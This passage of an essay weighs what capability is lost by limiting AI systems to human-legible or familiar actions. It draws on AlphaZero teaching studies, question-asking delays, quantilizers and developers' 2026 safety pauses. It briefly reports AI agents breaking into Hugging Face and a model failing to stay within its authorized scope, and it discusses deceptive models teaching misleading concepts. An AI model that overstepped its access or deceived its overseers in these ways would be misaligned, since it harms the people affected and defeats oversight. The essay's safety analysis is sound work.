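| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
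| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square it would soon have to leave. The grandmaster moved it straight to its final square, which looks more efficient. But AlphaZero's detour tempted Black into pushing a pawn, which left a gap that exposed Black's king enough for White to sacrifice its queen several moves later. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the detour "clever". On new puzzles about the same concept, the grandmaster's score rose from zero to two out of four.

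The four players' combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. If the puzzles were all equally hard, chance alone would produce a difference that large only about one time in 40. However, the second set of puzzles may have been easier, and there was no comparison group of players who practised without AlphaZero's analysis. The fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle, and one player solved a puzzle but later failed another on the same concept. But some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and chose another, so they may have learned more than their scores show.

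The result makes it unlikely that everything a superhuman program knows is beyond people, but it doesn't establish how much is. Schut and colleagues had already removed concepts that another network couldn't learn from examples, and their method could find only concepts that correspond to a single direction. They also didn't test how well AlphaZero would play if it had to rely on concepts that grandmasters understood, which a designer would need to know to estimate the ceiling on capability. The students were among the best players in the world, and they knew the rules of the game completely. Hospital staff would find it much harder to learn a new concept of disease from an AI, because they couldn't test it the way players can test a chess idea on a board.

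A program that could talk might teach better than a set of puzzles. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model should keep track of what its user knows and explain its concepts in stages. It gives the hypothetical example of a chess program that detects when a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, and designs puzzles to suit. Developers could also add words to a model's vocabulary for concepts that have no human name, so that the model and its users could discuss them.

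Their examples are hypothetical. They expect the method to be hard to evaluate because the person's replies become part of the process, so every conversation goes differently. They also say the method is poorly suited to dangerous cases. A deceptive model could teach a misleading concept, and even an honest conversation may leave out something important. They suggest that researchers could question a model while altering its internal activity and check whether its explanations match what they see, but nobody has shown that this catches a capable deceiver. Teaching may therefore extend what people can do with cooperative models without making an untrusted model safe.

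### Waiting for answers

Teaching people and asking them questions both take time. Taylor and colleagues want systems to ask the user only when necessary, which matters more the faster an AI works. Suppose a project would take people 100 hours, and a cautious AI needs two hours of human answers to finish it, while a rival without these limits needs none.

| Speed compared with people | Unlimited AI | AI that asks | How many times longer |
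|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 hours | 12 hours | 1.2 |
| 100 times | 1 hour | 3 hours | 3 |
| 1,000 times | 6 minutes | 2 hours 6 minutes | 21 |

The penalty grows with capability even though the number of questions stays the same. To stay within 20% of its rival's time at the highest speed, the cautious AI could use only about 72 seconds of human attention. It could work on other projects while it waits, so a company with many projects would lose less than the table suggests. But people still have to answer the questions, and work that depends on an answer has to wait for it.

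### Solutions that nobody would have tried

The chess puzzles also give a rough idea of what limiting an AI to familiar actions would exclude. Before any teaching, the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move a quarter of the time, so a rule that allowed any move a grandmaster might play would exclude few of these moves individually. But if a plan needs five such moves in a row, and a grandmaster has a one in four chance of finding each, they would play the whole plan about once in 1,000 attempts. A quantilizer that keeps the best 1% of whole plans could raise that to about one in ten at most.

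The loss of capability matters more when no familiar solution works. For most jobs, people have at least one method that works, so losing a slightly better one matters little. In medicine, the familiar treatments may all have failed, and a limit that rules out unfamiliar ones then rules out any remaining cure.

But the limit was meant to exclude some of these solutions. In Taylor and colleagues' example, people would probably approve if the AI rented computers to search through possible remedies. They might object if it built ever more robotic laboratories, which could test remedies quickly but do great damage to the natural world. If we compared AIs only by how fast they found the cure, we would count losing the laboratories as a disadvantage. A fair estimate of lost competitiveness has to subtract the harm the faster system would have done, and a developer who doesn't pay for that harm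 has little reason to subtract it.

### Would developers pay?

In 2026 several developers accepted delays for safety. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

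Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company had dropped this promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

These decisions are less contradictory than they look. Under the delay formula, a two-week pause in all training sets a developer back about as much as a permanent 6% compute penalty, and OpenAI paused only part of its training. A 50% penalty would set a developer back three months. The pauses also followed specific incidents or failed tests, when releasing a model could have hurt a company more than waiting. A legible world model would put a developer at a disadvantage even when nothing had gone wrong. Developers' conduct in 2026 is therefore good evidence that they will accept short delays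 after a visible failure, but weak evidence that they would accept a lasting disadvantage.

The condition that Anthropic adopted shows how such a handicap might interact with competition. A developer with a six-month lead could accept a three-month delay and stay ahead, but one with a one-month lead would fall two months behind. In a closer race, fewer developers could accept the limit without losing their lead, and a penalty that grew with compute would eventually erase any lead.

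Buyers might pay for legibility itself. Madsen and colleagues point out that a user of Steerling-8B can trace an answer to concepts and to similar training passages, then strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model. This control is still imperfect. In tests that combined the strength of the concept with the quality of the writing, strengthening a concept inside the model scored 1.15 out of 2, even after training designed to improve it. That is about the same as the 1.16 an earlier version scored when the researchers simply described the concept in the prompt. Suppressing a concept or explaining an error to a regulator may prove more valuable, but a customer who only wants better writing has little reason to pay extra yet.

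If every developer adopted the same limit, none would fall behind the others, but all would progress more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a company that believed its rivals were cheating could leave it.

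### Are limited systems enough?

Some people who favour conservative limits think the most important tasks don't require the most capable system anyone could build. A limited system might find a cure for Parkinson's disease three months later than a more capable one would have. The delay would harm patients, but the cure would work just as well. On this view, designers should ask whether a system is good enough for a given task, and many tasks will have a level of performance beyond which more capability adds little.

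The opposite view is that rivals without limits will make limited systems irrelevant. This argument is strongest where success depends on being better than someone else. In chess, the standard rating formula gives a player rated 75 points below an opponent an expected score of 39%, which is a tolerable handicap, but a player rated 400 points below can expect only 9%. Financial trading and war are more like chess than like medicine, so a lag that hardly matters in a laboratory could be decisive there. Companies also compete for customers and investors, so a developer whose systems are good enough for every important task could still go out of business.

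A limited system that does its own job perfectly still doesn't stop someone else's AI from causing a disaster, so the case for limited systems is strongest where they can also reduce the danger from unlimited ones. Software security may be one such area. If a legible system proves that a program has no flaw of a certain kind, even an attacker with a much larger model can't find one. The attacker has to look for something the proof didn't cover, such as a hardware fault or an employee who can be tricked. ARIA's cybersecurity projects will help show how much of the software people depend on can be proved free of such flaws. Nobody has a comparable method for protecting people from manipulation or an army from a better strategist, so there a limited system would have to be nearly as capable as its opponent.
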